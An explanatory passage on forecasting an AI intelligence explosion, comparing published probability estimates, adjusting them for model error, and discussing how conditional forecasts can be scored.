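Some pairs of estimates cannot even be ranked. Compared with Forethought's 57%, Lifland's 30% for superintelligence within one year of an automated coder counts from an easier milestone and probably requires a more demanding outcome, both of which lower the probability. Lifland also lets the supply of chips grow, which raises it. No published model puts an automated coder, superintelligence and Forethought's years of progress on one scale. A reader can guess how many years of progress superintelligence requires, but any conversion then depends on that guess.

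### Allowing for errors in the model

A share of model runs leaves out the chance that the model itself is wrong. A reader can turn the share into a credence by averaging over the possibilities:

credence = chance the model is right × its result + chance it is wrong × the probability in that case

For example, Forethought's equation assumes that extra labour can replace scarce computing power fairly well. Suppose a reader sees a 40% chance that computing power is a much tighter bottleneck, and would then give an explosion a 30% chance because the initial speed-up might still be large. The result is:

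0.6 × 0.57 + 0.4 × 0.30 ≈ 46%

A common shortcut is to multiply 57% by the 60% chance that the model is right, which gives 34%. This is correct only if no explosion can happen when the model is wrong. Accounting for the chance that the model is wrong can also raise the probability of an extreme outcome. Forethought's model gives no chance of 30 years of progress within one year, but the researchers acknowledge that AI might discover a radically new method. If there is a 40% chance that the model is wrong, and a 2% chance of the outcome in that case, the probability rises from zero to 0.8%.

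A revision to another forecast suggests that model errors can be large. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's median date for the full automation of coding moved by roughly three to five years between April and December 2025. Most of the shift came from changes in how the group modelled the automation of AI research, and new data had a smaller effect. Readers could not have told from the earlier model's spread of results how much its structure mattered.

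Credences don't need a separate discount for model weaknesses. Clark, Lifland and METR's respondents could all allow for weaknesses in any model they used when they gave their figures, so discounting those figures again would count the same doubt twice.

### Scoring conditional forecasts

Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If METR's event does not happen before 2029, the superforecasters' 8% will score 0.006 and the experts' 20% will score 0.04. If it does happen, the scores will be 0.85 and 0.64, respectively.

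Nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition never occurs. If AI never fully automates AI research, the 57% estimate will go untested, as would an estimate of 1% or 99%. A forecaster who considers full automation very unlikely therefore risks little by making a bold claim about what would follow it.

Forethought's estimate will be hard to score even if automation arrives, because an explosion helped by extra chips would not show that software alone was enough. If there were extra chips and no pause but still no explosion, that would be clearer evidence against a high probability, since extra chips should only make an explosion more likely.

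A forecaster can reduce the problem by publishing three probabilities: the chance of automation by a given date, the chance of an explosion if it arrives by then, and the chance of one if it doesn't. If automation doesn't arrive by that date, the first and third can still be scored.

Another approach is to find nearer-term events that would change the forecast. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about risks from AI and produced 75 questions about such events. A question's value can be measured by how much its answer should change a forecaster's view of the larger question. Forecasters could use the same method for an intelligence explosion, for example by asking whether research slows when a company gives its AI systems less computing power for experiments.

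But accuracy on near-term forecasts does not always distinguish between the competing views. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares survey respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The later group predicted 2025's progress slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups could predict the next year's benchmark results and still disagree about what automation would lead to.

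### A sceptical and a high estimate compared

Erdil's 10% and Forethought's 57% seem to differ almost sixfold, but only Forethought assumes that automation happens.

One event that both estimates could cover is software progress at ten times its recent pace for three months after full automation, with little growth in chips. Forethought has not published a probability for this event, but one can be calculated from its rule for doubling times. In the model, software has recently doubled every three months, so the event requires ten doublings in three months. With p at 0.3 and the limit 11 years away, this happens at some point in a little under 60% of runs. Switching to this event therefore barely changes Forethought's estimate.

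Erdil's estimate rises considerably if we condition on automation. If AI research has the same 30% chance of full automation that he gives remote work, and the event he forecasts requires that automation, his 10% becomes about 33%.

| Step | Erdil | Forethought |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 10% | 57% |
| Same event | 10% | A little under 60% |
| Both assume full automation | 33% | A little under 60% |
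| Both allow for errors in the model | 33% | About 46% |

The last step uses the earlier illustration of a tighter computing bottleneck, so readers who view that bottleneck differently will get a different result. About 13 points of the original 47-percentage-point gap remain, and they reflect a real disagreement, mostly about how far extra thinking can make up for a fixed number of experiments.

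The conditional comparison leaves out the forecasters' views about automation, which a dated forecast has to include. Forethought's 46% has no date, but multiplying it by Clark's 60% probability of automation by the end of 2029 gives about 28% by then, compared with Erdil's 10% by April 2035. The first figure is 2.8 times the second, with a factor of 2 coming from automation (60% against 30%) and a factor of 1.4 from what follows it (46% against 33%). Ratios are better than percentage points here because the split does not depend on which factor is changed first.

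The split depends on using 30% as a stand-in for Erdil's probability of automated AI research. At 40%, his implied conditional probability would fall to 25%, and the factors would become 1.5 for automation and 1.8 for what follows. But Clark's deadline is more than six years earlier than Erdil's, so both versions understate how much the two forecasters disagree about automation.

No conversion can remove that disagreement, because people draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on the Georgetown University research centre's July 2025 expert workshop, describes some observers who see the growing use of AI in AI research as a sign that full automation is coming, and others who see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.
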